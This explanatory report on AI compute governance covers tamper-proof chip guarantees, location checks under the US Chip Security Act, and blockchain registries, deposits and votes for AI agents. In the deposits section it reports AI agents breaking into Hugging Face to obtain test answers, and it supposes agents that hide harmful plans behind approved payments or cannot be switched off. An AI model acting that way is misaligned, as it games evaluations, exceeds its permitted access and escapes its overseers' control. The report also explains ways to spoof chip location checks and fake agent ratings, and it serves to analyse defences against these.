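The enclosure also has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip and cope with breakdowns. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, the reference cluster would stop about 27 times a day. Many of these faults wouldn't require opening a case, but some would, and a technician can't repair a device that destroys itself when opened. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside each enclosure. They also suggest a simpler enclosure that only shows signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors visit regularly.

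### The 2027 goal

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG in large-scale use by 2027, because companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might still be using them when much more dangerous AI arrived. By their estimates, the integrated version can no longer meet that date. If a chip maker started work in December 2026, its new chips would replace the old ones between 2030 and 2034. A retrofit could have been ready between 2027 and 2029 if a well-funded project had begun when the report appeared in April 2025.

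The known funding is small for such a project. The roadmap calls for $10 million to $100 million, and its four parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work, not counting the work of combining them into a finished device. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in expected grants from three donors, including $2.7 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Most of it was for three companies, with about $1.3 million for two projects at Earendil, $1.2 million for Amodo Design and $461,000 for TamperSec. About $1 million was for researchers at four American universities.

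Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, open until June 2025, offered a further $2 million to $10 million. It covered work on several kinds of chip control, including an organisation dedicated to building flexHEG. Even if all of the money had gone to flexHEG, the two programmes together would have provided at most about $14 million, near the bottom of the roadmap's range.

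Petrie and Aarne mention a working prototype that monitors a chip by measuring its power use in fine detail. It covers only a small part of the FlexHEG design. Measuring power can help reveal what kind of work a chip is doing, but it can't count operations across 50,000 chips or enforce a rule that five governments have signed.

### Attackers who own the chip

Researchers with physical access have already defeated some existing trusted hardware. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, only four devices on the market had the highest US rating for tamper protection. Nobody had publicly broken them, but they were specialised security processors. Petrie and Aarne believe a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available, though they couldn't estimate the cost per device.

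That cost matters more for attacks that require opening many chips. A spy might need to open only one to steal a model's weights, but a developer trying to evade a compute cap would have to open thousands without an inspector noticing or an employee telling anyone. FlexHEG is therefore better suited to limiting large training runs than to protecting secrets that can be stolen from a single chip.

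Longview, following CNAS, distinguishes attackers by how much they fear getting caught. An ordinary company isn't looking for ways to break the rules. A covert attacker will break them if nobody is likely to find out, and Longview thinks chip controls can deter this group. But if a hostile state is willing to break the rules openly, Longview expects that nothing could stop it from tampering successfully. Petrie and colleagues hope that even the most powerful states could not easily abandon an agreement enforced by flexHEG, which is hard to reconcile with Longview's view. For now, Longview's view seems more realistic, since a state that had decided to leave could take its chips apart in its own laboratories without hiding the work.

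FlexHEG would also give attackers a new target, because a flaw in the guarantee processor could affect every chip that had one. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that a security company changed a model's answers through server-management parts beside the AI chips, and some versions of flexHEG would reuse such parts. Dalrymple expects formal proofs to remove exploitable bugs from the software, citing a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017. Dalrymple thinks AI should make such proofs much cheaper, but a lot of development work remains. Dalrymple is less certain that engineers can secure the hardware against physical attacks.

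### Owners who suspect a back door

Chinese and American companies would each have good reason to distrust a guarantee processor designed in the other's country. Publishing the design helps, but reviewers can miss a subtle weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

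The finished chip may also differ from the published design. Chip designers buy blocks of circuitry from outside suppliers, and a malicious supplier could hide a harmful circuit in one of them. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes a tool from the University of Florida that found a hidden circuit built to leak an encryption key. The result is encouraging but limited, because the researchers had planted the circuit themselves. Such tools would have much less to search in a simple, open guarantee processor than in a whole AI chip.

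If two blocs of countries can't agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with a guarantee processor from each bloc. The device would lock unless both processors produced the same output, so neither bloc could secretly permit a forbidden training run. They think this might raise the extra cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price. But using two processors creates another kill switch, since either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor produce a different output. Three processors from different makers, with the majority deciding, would prevent any one maker from doing this, but it would be hard to find a third maker that both blocs considered independent.

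### Capture of the signers

Any group that controls enough signatures can change the rules. If updates need signatures from five of seven governments, an alliance of five could write a rule that favoured its own companies. Because an update can also change the update mechanism itself, the alliance could replace the other two governments on the list of signers and keep control permanently.

A higher threshold makes capture harder but deadlock easier. If five of seven governments must sign an update, any three can block it, and if all seven must sign, any one can. If chips also stop when their rules expire, the blocking governments can shut down every flexHEG chip by refusing to sign. The signers could avoid this by letting the old rules continue during a disagreement, but then a government that preferred the old rules would have a strong reason to block any update.

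Dalrymple's permanent limits on future updates would be the best protection against capture, if engineers could build them. Until they can, protection depends more on the signers' independence than on the signature scheme, as with Buterin's three bodies.

### Who makes chip makers install it

Chip companies probably won't develop flexHEG on their own, as IFP warns, though they do restrict their own hardware when they benefit from it. Longview mentions Apple, which designs iPhones to prevent people from installing apps from outside its store, and Nvidia, which limited cryptocurrency mining on some graphics chips to keep enough available for gamers. A guarantee processor that lets foreign governments block a customer's work is much harder to sell.

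Petrie and colleagues hope that companies will begin with features their customers already want. AI developers want to protect their models from theft, which requires much of the same encryption, attestation and tamper detection as FlexHEG. Governments could then require these features, first in data centres abroad and later at home. US export rules announced in January 2025 would have started this process by requiring strong security at some foreign data centres, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would scrap them. Developers still want protection against theft, but that gives a company no reason to let anyone else write rules for its chips.

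A worldwide scheme would need governments even more. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to approve the design, watch the factories and keep a register of powerful chips, including those without guarantee processors. National intelligence agencies would search for secret data centres. Consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt.

Any country able to make AI chips could still leave by producing them without guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to estimate when countries would prefer to stay. In their example, early detection limits a defector's chance of winning the AI race to 75 percent, uncontrolled development carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and victory is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, the value of leaving is roughly:

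0.75 × 0.90 × 1.5 = 1.01

Staying is worth 1, so the two choices are about equal. Earlier detection or a greater risk of catastrophe would favour staying. But a government that thought victory worth twice the existing balance would value leaving at 1.35. No processor in its current chips could stop it from building new chips.

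## Chip location checks and the US Chip Security Act

FlexHEG would take years to build, but many AI chips on sale today can sign a message with their own key. Location checks use this ability to estimate which country a chip is in. They give evidence to the officials who enforce US export controls, the rules on who may buy American AI chips, but they don't limit what a chip computes or stop it from working in the wrong place. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make companies keep track of advanced chips after export.

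### How many chips reach China illegally

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, can block a sale to a Chinese company. It has far less control over a chip that a company in Malaysia buys legally and resells. Erich Grunewald, who studies compute governance, describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears.

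Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute, and enough for 13 clusters the size of the one in the reference training run. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI reached the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of about 530,000. It then estimated the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each one sold, which gave a median of about 700,000. The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that becomes known, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

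Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are broadly similar. But ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a nonfactor". In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson says recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products. Court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. The same article reports that Lava, an Israeli security company, found 32 banned Nvidia chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom but couldn't tell where they physically were.

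Smugglers can fool inspectors who visit data centres. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men allegedly filled a facility with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers, while the real servers were already in China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A dummy server with a copied sticker still can't sign a message, because it has no working chip inside.

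### Timing a signed reply

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several ways to locate a chip and finds that measuring signal delay is the most promising. The check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip's owner can't prepare a reply in advance without knowing the number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
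3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's registered public key.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Suppose the server is in Singapore, the chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so it had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond:

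5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

Fibre isn't the fastest possible route, though. A radio signal through the air travels at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 300 km per millisecond:

5 ms × 300 km per ms = 1,500 km

Nothing can travel faster than light, so whatever signed the reply is within 1,500 km of Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so the check rules out Shenzhen, though it doesn't prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur.

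A chip usually looks farther away than it is because internet cables rarely run straight, busy networks delay data, and the chip takes a moment to sign. Its replies to several landmark servers narrow down the location. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a start-up that located an H100 to within 500 km by timing signals to Google's data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 km) and considers this enough to identify the country almost every time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

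This accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. Chips near some borders will also be hard to place. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, and a median error of 100 km means that half the errors are larger.

### Making a chip look nearer

A chip's owner can easily make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply or sending the reply by a longer route. That doesn't help a smuggler who has to make a chip in Shenzhen look close to Singapore. The round trip between the two cities takes at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light, so a reply from Shenzhen can't reach Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request.

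Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could still fool a careless checker with a private fibre line or another unusually fast connection. If the checker assumes that every signal travels at fibre speed, it will treat a 10-millisecond reply as proof that the chip is within 1,000 km. A chip 1,400 km away with a direct radio link could reply in 9.3 milliseconds and pass. Using the speed of light in a vacuum prevents this, but it enlarges the area in which a chip can pass. More landmark servers near approved data centres would shrink that area, because a chip at an approved site could then reply within a millisecond or two.

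An attacker who took over a landmark server could report false times. The smuggler could also steal the chip's private key, leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to sign replies with it, and move the chip to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might extract the key from Nvidia's current chips, though a tamper-resistant enclosure like flexHEG's would make this harder.

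### Hardware fingerprints

Tee and Happel suggest identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a key. Their program makes different parts of the chip race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the parts reach the counter varies slightly from chip to chip, and the program records this order as a fingerprint.

The landmark server also sends a random number, called a seed, which changes the timing of the race and therefore the fingerprint. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. The server would use each seed only once, so a smuggler couldn't resend an old answer.

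Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the program ten times on each with two different seeds, 480 runs in all. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. The result is promising, but the sample is small. At an error rate of 1.2 percent, one round of checks on the reference cluster's 50,000 chips would misidentify about 600 of them, and 50,000 chips are harder to tell apart than 24. Tee and Happel also haven't tested whether shipping, ageing or a change of temperature alters a chip's fingerprint.

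Speed is a more basic problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is hundreds of times longer than the signal's journey. If a smuggler could make the program run just 1 percent faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, the reply would be ready 29 milliseconds early:

29 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 2,900 km

That is enough to move the chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen without changing the total delay. Fingerprints could still help if combined with a quick signed reply. The signed reply would limit the distance, and an occasional fingerprint test would catch a stolen key. But a smuggler with a stolen key could answer the quick check locally and relay the fingerprint test to the real chip, so the test still needs to become much faster or much more predictable.

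### Chips that don't answer

A chip that stops responding to location checks may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or disconnected from the internet for security. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. At that rate, the reference cluster would lose about 225 chips a year to faults. A few unresponsive chips are therefore little cause for concern, but if 5,000 stop responding in a month, someone should visit the site.

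Location checks also don't work while chips are in a crate, and most smuggling happens on the way to the customer. US authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments to cover this gap. I-Connect007 reports that some trackers are about the size of a smartphone, and that smugglers inspect the boxes to find them.

For silent chips that have supposedly arrived, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or a similar office. Suppose the owner of 50,000 chips has secretly sold a tenth of them. If BIS asks for 30, the chance that at least one is missing is:

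1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96, or 96 percent

The embassy would have to check that each chip works and is the one requested. Even then, the request only shows that the owner has broken the rules, and BIS still has to investigate and impose a penalty. This may take too long, because a smuggled cluster could complete the reference run in 58 days, whereas Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling, before handing the case to the Justice Department. If the owner is a shell company, there may be nobody left to punish.

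### Nvidia's tracking software

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that checking a chip's location by signal delay would be feasible in two to four years. But in December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it was already building software to monitor its customers' chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. An Nvidia official said the software could estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with the company's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it.

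The resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program's code is public, so customers can see what it collects. The program works on the H100's generation of chips, but only the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, provide signed attestations. Nvidia has much less reason to trust an unsigned report from a customer who wants to cheat.

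On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of the tens of millions of processors that Nvidia says are in service. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or which chip models it covers, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't announced any penalties for refusing. Nvidia can make the tool a condition of new purchases, but this gives it little power over smugglers who already have the chips.

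### The bill's route through Congress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a version in the House. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill covered high-performance AI chips in two export categories. Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism", such as regular location checks, before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location checks.

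Chip makers resisted. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling, and an industry group that includes Nvidia called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, shortly after the Super Micro charges. The House committee on China said that the approved version requires location verification, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch. These accounts can both be true because, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* explains, physical checks also count as a mechanism, so a company would have to verify where its chips are but could choose how. The Commerce Department could require a second method and,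 according to ZDNet Korea, could waive some of the rules if they threatened US competitiveness.

A scandal at Nvidia then gave the bill new momentum. In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset and close to Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang admitted an affair, resigned, and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

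Supporters added the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last leader to approve the bill's inclusion. Congress had not voted on the final package by 5 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes a Brookings researcher who expects Trump to sign the package because he wants the military spending.

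Eastland describes the required mechanism as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text keeps both options, a company might comply with records and inspections alone, so the law would not guarantee that any chip could report its location. A smuggler could still switch off a chip that did. Congress would set the requirement, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, and chip companies would do most of the checking.

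### Cost, security and China's suspicions

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale and that honest companies would bear the cost while smugglers found ways around it. The cost argument now looks weak. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the chip software at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, while prosecutors value the servers in the Super Micro case alone at $2.5 billion. False alarms could cost customers more than the technology, since each one might lead to an inspection or a return request.

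Hoefer also fears that attackers could exploit a tracking feature or use it to find sensitive data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, responds that a location check reveals only a chip's approximate region, and that operators already collect far more revealing data, such as each chip's power use. This is a good answer for a check that uses a simple signed reply, but a weaker one for a monitoring program like Fleet Intelligence, which sends much more than a location to Nvidia's servers.

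China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies. In August 2025 the state news agency Xinhua accused the United States of running a "surveillance empire", and Chinese authorities reportedly advised companies against using Nvidia's H20 chip, according to Garattoni's *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência*. Some American proposals make these suspicions easier to understand. Kellerman quotes a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for chips that switch themselves off when they leave an authorised area.

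A location check can work without an off switch, but it requires trust in whoever runs the landmark servers. Kellerman worries less about China than about the effect on America's allies, who would have to let US companies track some of their most valuable equipment. Even if the companies kept the records, the US government could subpoena them. Allies could ask to run some of the servers, but US export law would still determine where the chips may go.

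### Renting a chip in another country

A Chinese company can also rent a chip in Malaysia and use it over the internet. The chip passes every location check because it never moves. Epoch AI leaves this kind of use out of its smuggling estimate because US rules have generally allowed it.

An AI model's weights can suggest which chips trained it, but they don't show whether those chips were smuggled into China or rented in a data centre abroad. In November 2026 the research group UnemploymentLabs examined several Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4. Developers start training with random weights, and the pattern of those numbers depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports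 that the patterns matched Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China.

The Commerce Department has begun to restrict renting with a separate rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Some overseas data centres now need a licence to supply significant computing power to a company with headquarters in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). To enforce this, officials have to know who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. Hoefer recommended this kind of customer check in 2025 as an alternative to tracking chips, but the two work better together, because customer records can reveal a prohibited customer and a location check can show that the data centre still has the chips it claims to be renting out.

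## Blockchain rules for AI agents: registries, deposits and votes

Customer records can show who rents an AI chip, but not what the software running on it does. That software may be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision and sometimes spends money or signs agreements. A public blockchain could hold an agent's money, release it only under set conditions, and keep a record that the agent's owner can't edit.

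Software can't easily open a bank account, but it can hold a private key and pay with it. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, Algithami (2026) points out that a wrong answer from a weather service does little harm, whereas a blockchain payment is final and anyone who obtains the private key controls the money. The agents in the survey range from those that only read blockchain data, to those that draft payments for a person to approve, to those that sign payments alone or in teams.

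### The three registries of ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard way for agents to find and assess agents they have never dealt with. The standard consists of three public registries run by smart contracts, and has been in use on Ethereum since 29 January 2026.

- *Identity.* Each agent gets a number and a link to a file that describes what it does and how to reach it. The entry is a token, which its owner can sell.
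- *Reputation.* Clients post ratings, with labels such as "uptime". Owners can't rate their own agents from their registered accounts. A client can withdraw a rating but not erase it.
- *Validation.* An agent asks an independent checker to verify a piece of work, and the checker posts the result. The checker might repeat the work, check a cryptographic proof or rely on an attestation from trusted hardware.

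The registries only provide information, so an agent with terrible ratings, or no entry at all, can still make payments on Ethereum unless the other party refuses to deal with it. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification leaves penalties to other systems and states that registration can't guarantee that an agent works as advertised or isn't malicious.

A fraudster could also buy a registry entry with good ratings and run different software under that identity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends tying an identity to the agent's operator, software version, spending authority and permitted tasks, so that a change in any of them would be visible.

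### Half a million entries, few working agents

The survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), since updated with data to 1 September 2026, counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains. The reputation registry had 505,567 ratings from only 21,872 addresses. A single address wrote every rating on one blockchain.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the three busiest blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They looked for signs that one person was using many accounts to pose as different reviewers, which is called a Sybil attack.

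| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appeared to be Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

They found that the validation registry, which could provide the strongest evidence, was the only registry that nobody had launched on any of the three.

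Ratings are easy to fake because the version in use lets almost anyone rate an agent without having dealt with it. It also lets them post almost any number. To move an agent's average from m to a target T after n ratings, an attacker needs one rating of:

(n + 1) × T − n × m

If an agent has nine ratings that average 40, an attacker can raise the average to 95 with a single rating of 590 (10 × 95 − 9 × 40). A client could ignore ratings above 100, but the attacker could then reach the same average with 99 ratings of 100. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation on Ethereum at 5.5 cents. If each fake rating costs that much, the 99 ratings cost about $5.45.

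An earlier draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. The limit would have stopped the rating of 590, but the authorisation rule would have let an agent approve its own fake clients and refuse the unhappy ones. The specification instead advises clients to count only reviewers they trust. This is sensible, but clients still have to find trustworthy reviewers.

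A good rating also doesn't limit how much a client can lose. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting payments by the amount of trust honest agents have extended. If honest agents are willing to risk $2,000 on a group of accounts, the group can't increase that total by creating more accounts. A simple spending cap in the agent's own account would help too. Ethereum already supports accounts that give an agent limited authority, which its owner can withdraw, but Shen and colleagues found references to the relevant standards in only 2 of 560 software projects.

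So far, little money is at risk. Shen and colleagues examined 432,913 payments made on one blockchain through x402, a payment system for agents. The payments totaled $130,171, and most of that moved on a single day, when accounts passed much of the same money from one to the next. The median payment was about a tenth of a cent. The study leaves out other blockchains and some payments on this one, but it provides no evidence of a large agent economy that already needs governing.

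### One purchase from proposal to record

Several designs go further than a registry and require approval before an agent can act. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent wants to pay an unfamiliar supplier $40,000 for surgical gloves. The hospital keeps the money in a smart contract, so the agent can't spend it alone. Combining the main proposals, the purchase might go like this:

1. *Proposal.* The agent submits the supplier's account, the price and the delivery date in a standard format. Algithami wants such a format so that software can check exactly what an agent intends to do.
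2. *Risk checks.* Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, use three kinds of checker for AI decisions. Here, ordinary software would check the spending limit, AI models would compare the price with the market, and human experts would examine anything unusual.
3. *Vote.* Each checker puts down a deposit and submits a sealed vote. The checkers reveal their votes only after everyone has submitted one, so that nobody can copy the majority. Larger deposits carry more weight.
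4. *Execution.* If the vote passes, the smart contract sets the $40,000 aside for the supplier and pays it when the hospital confirms delivery.
5. *Record.* The blockchain stores the result and a fingerprint of the evidence. Algithami would also record which policy the checkers applied, so that an auditor could later tell a bad rule from a bad decision.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their voting system reaches correct decisions even if 30 percent of participants are dishonest. But honest participants can still be wrong. In tests on AI reasoning, the system was right 72.4 percent of the time. That was better than the alternatives, but not accurate enough to approve a hospital's purchases without further review.

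### Separation of powers and an on-chain court

In many current systems, the same agent makes a plan, carries it out and judges the result. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes dividing these jobs among three branches, much as a constitution divides a government. One branch writes the limits of each task into smart contracts. Agents in a second branch do the work inside trusted hardware. A third branch checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step.

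Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members vote on decisions through smart contracts. If the glove supplier's agent had forged a safety certificate, the Judicial DAO could take its deposit and suspend its payments. The rule-making branch could then change the rules for every other agent.

Separating the branches should catch some mistakes, for the same reason that companies don't let the person who orders goods also approve the invoice. It would offer much less protection if the same people controlled all three. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which is developing the system and its token. Ruan illustrates the design with an imagined financial settlement instead of a working one, and accepts that more work is needed on why participants should see the court's decisions as legitimate.

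Shen and colleagues looked for agents that monitor whether others carry out a vote's decision, and found no project that reported using them in production. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents, only two of which were final.

### How large a deposit has to be

Most blockchain designs punish cheating by taking deposits, because their courts can't arrest anyone. An agent's owner locks up money in a smart contract before the agent starts work, and loses it if the agent cheats.

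Suppose cheating would gain an agent $1 million and the court catches 20 percent of cheats. If a cheat keeps the $1 million either way, the average profit from cheating is:

$1 million − 0.2 × deposit

The expected gain falls below zero only if the deposit is more than $5 million. If the court can also recover the $1 million from those it catches, a deposit above $4 million is enough. If it catches only 5 percent and recovers nothing, the deposit has to exceed $20 million.

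Deposits also cost honest owners money. At 5 percent interest, locking up $5 million costs $250,000 a year, so an honest business that expected to earn $100,000 from its agent would stay away. A 1 percent yearly risk of losing the deposit by mistake would add an expected $50,000 a year. Large deposits therefore favour large companies, as expensive licences do.

A deposit works like liability paid in advance, since the smart contract already holds the money even if the owner is anonymous or has no other assets.

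### Proving misconduct without rewarding the accuser

Whoever judges misconduct may profit from a guilty verdict. *ZK API Usage Credits*, published by Crapis and Buterin in February 2026, proposes a way to reduce this problem for people who use an AI company's models anonymously. The user makes two deposits, one for cheating that can be proved mathematically and one for conduct that somebody has to judge.

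The first deposit covers payment. The user gets numbered tickets, each good for one request, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the deposit and any refunds cover the cost. Each ticket corresponds to a straight line:

y = k + a × x

Here k is the user's secret key, a is different for each ticket, and x depends on the request. Each request reveals one point on the line, which isn't enough to work out k. If the user spends the same ticket twice, the company has two points. Suppose they are (2, 13) and (5, 22). The slope is (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, so k = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. The real numbers are far too large to guess, but the method is the same. Anyone who finds the key can claim the deposit.

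Some violations can't be proven mathematically, such as asking for help with a chemical in order to build a weapon. In these cases, the company can destroy the user's second deposit but can't keep it, so it gains nothing from a false accusation. The blockchain also records how often the company destroys deposits. A careless company could still punish innocent users, and the victims of a guilty user would get no compensation.

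The first deposit may also have a loophole. A commenter on the proposal asked what would stop users from using the service, then exposing their own key to claim the deposit back before the company collected its payment. The commenter suggested holding any claimed deposit for a while so that the company could object.

### Harms that no deposit covers

The $5 million deposit in the example depends on the cheat's gain, not the victims' losses. Suppose criminals pay an agent's owner $1 million to shut down a hospital network, and the attack does $500 million of damage. A deposit of slightly more than $5 million makes the attack unprofitable on average for the owner, but if the owner goes ahead anyway, the deposit covers only about 1 percent of the damage. If a hostile state offers $100 million instead, the necessary deposit rises to $500 million, and for an engineered pandemic no deposit would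 be large enough.

Deposits also deter cheating only if whoever decides to cheat cares about losing the money. An AI agent trained to finish a task might treat the loss of $5 million as acceptable, especially since the money belongs to its owner. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get answers to a test, so it isn't clear that a deposit would have discouraged them, though it might have led OpenAI to isolate them better. Deposits are probably most useful for making owners careful, and they do little about an agent that has no owner or that no one can switch off.

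### Actions outside the blockchain

The smart contract in the glove example can confirm that the hospital's money reached the right account, but it can't check whether the boxes contain gloves or rags. Somebody has to open them and report what's inside. An agent can also hide a harmful plan behind a harmless payment. It might get approval to rent a server for $200 and then use it to attack a power company. The blockchain would show no broken rules because the attack wouldn't be recorded there.

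An agent could avoid the checks by using a second account, which anyone can create for free. If the hospital keeps all its money in the smart contract, the agent can't spend that money from another account. But the agent could still earn money elsewhere or do damage that requires no money.

### Who holds the votes

A person's voting power in on-chain votes usually depends on how many tokens they hold or how much they have deposited. Token ownership tends to be very unequal. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported in 2022 that in several major DAOs, less than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the votes.

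In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds and used it to gain more than two thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. The attacker then passed a proposal that sent the project's money to the attacker's account, and repaid the loan in the same transaction. The project lost about $180 million, although its voting program had worked as written. A delay between the vote and the payment would have given other members time to react, but in a system that governs AI agents by vote, such a delay would also slow the response to a dangerous agent.

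Choosing voters at random makes it harder to buy a particular decision. Suppose dishonest people hold 30 percent of the deposits, and a system picks voters in proportion to their deposits. A panel of seven would have a dishonest majority about 13 percent of the time, and a panel of 25 less than 2 percent. But if dishonest people held 60 percent of the deposits, a larger panel would make a dishonest majority more likely.

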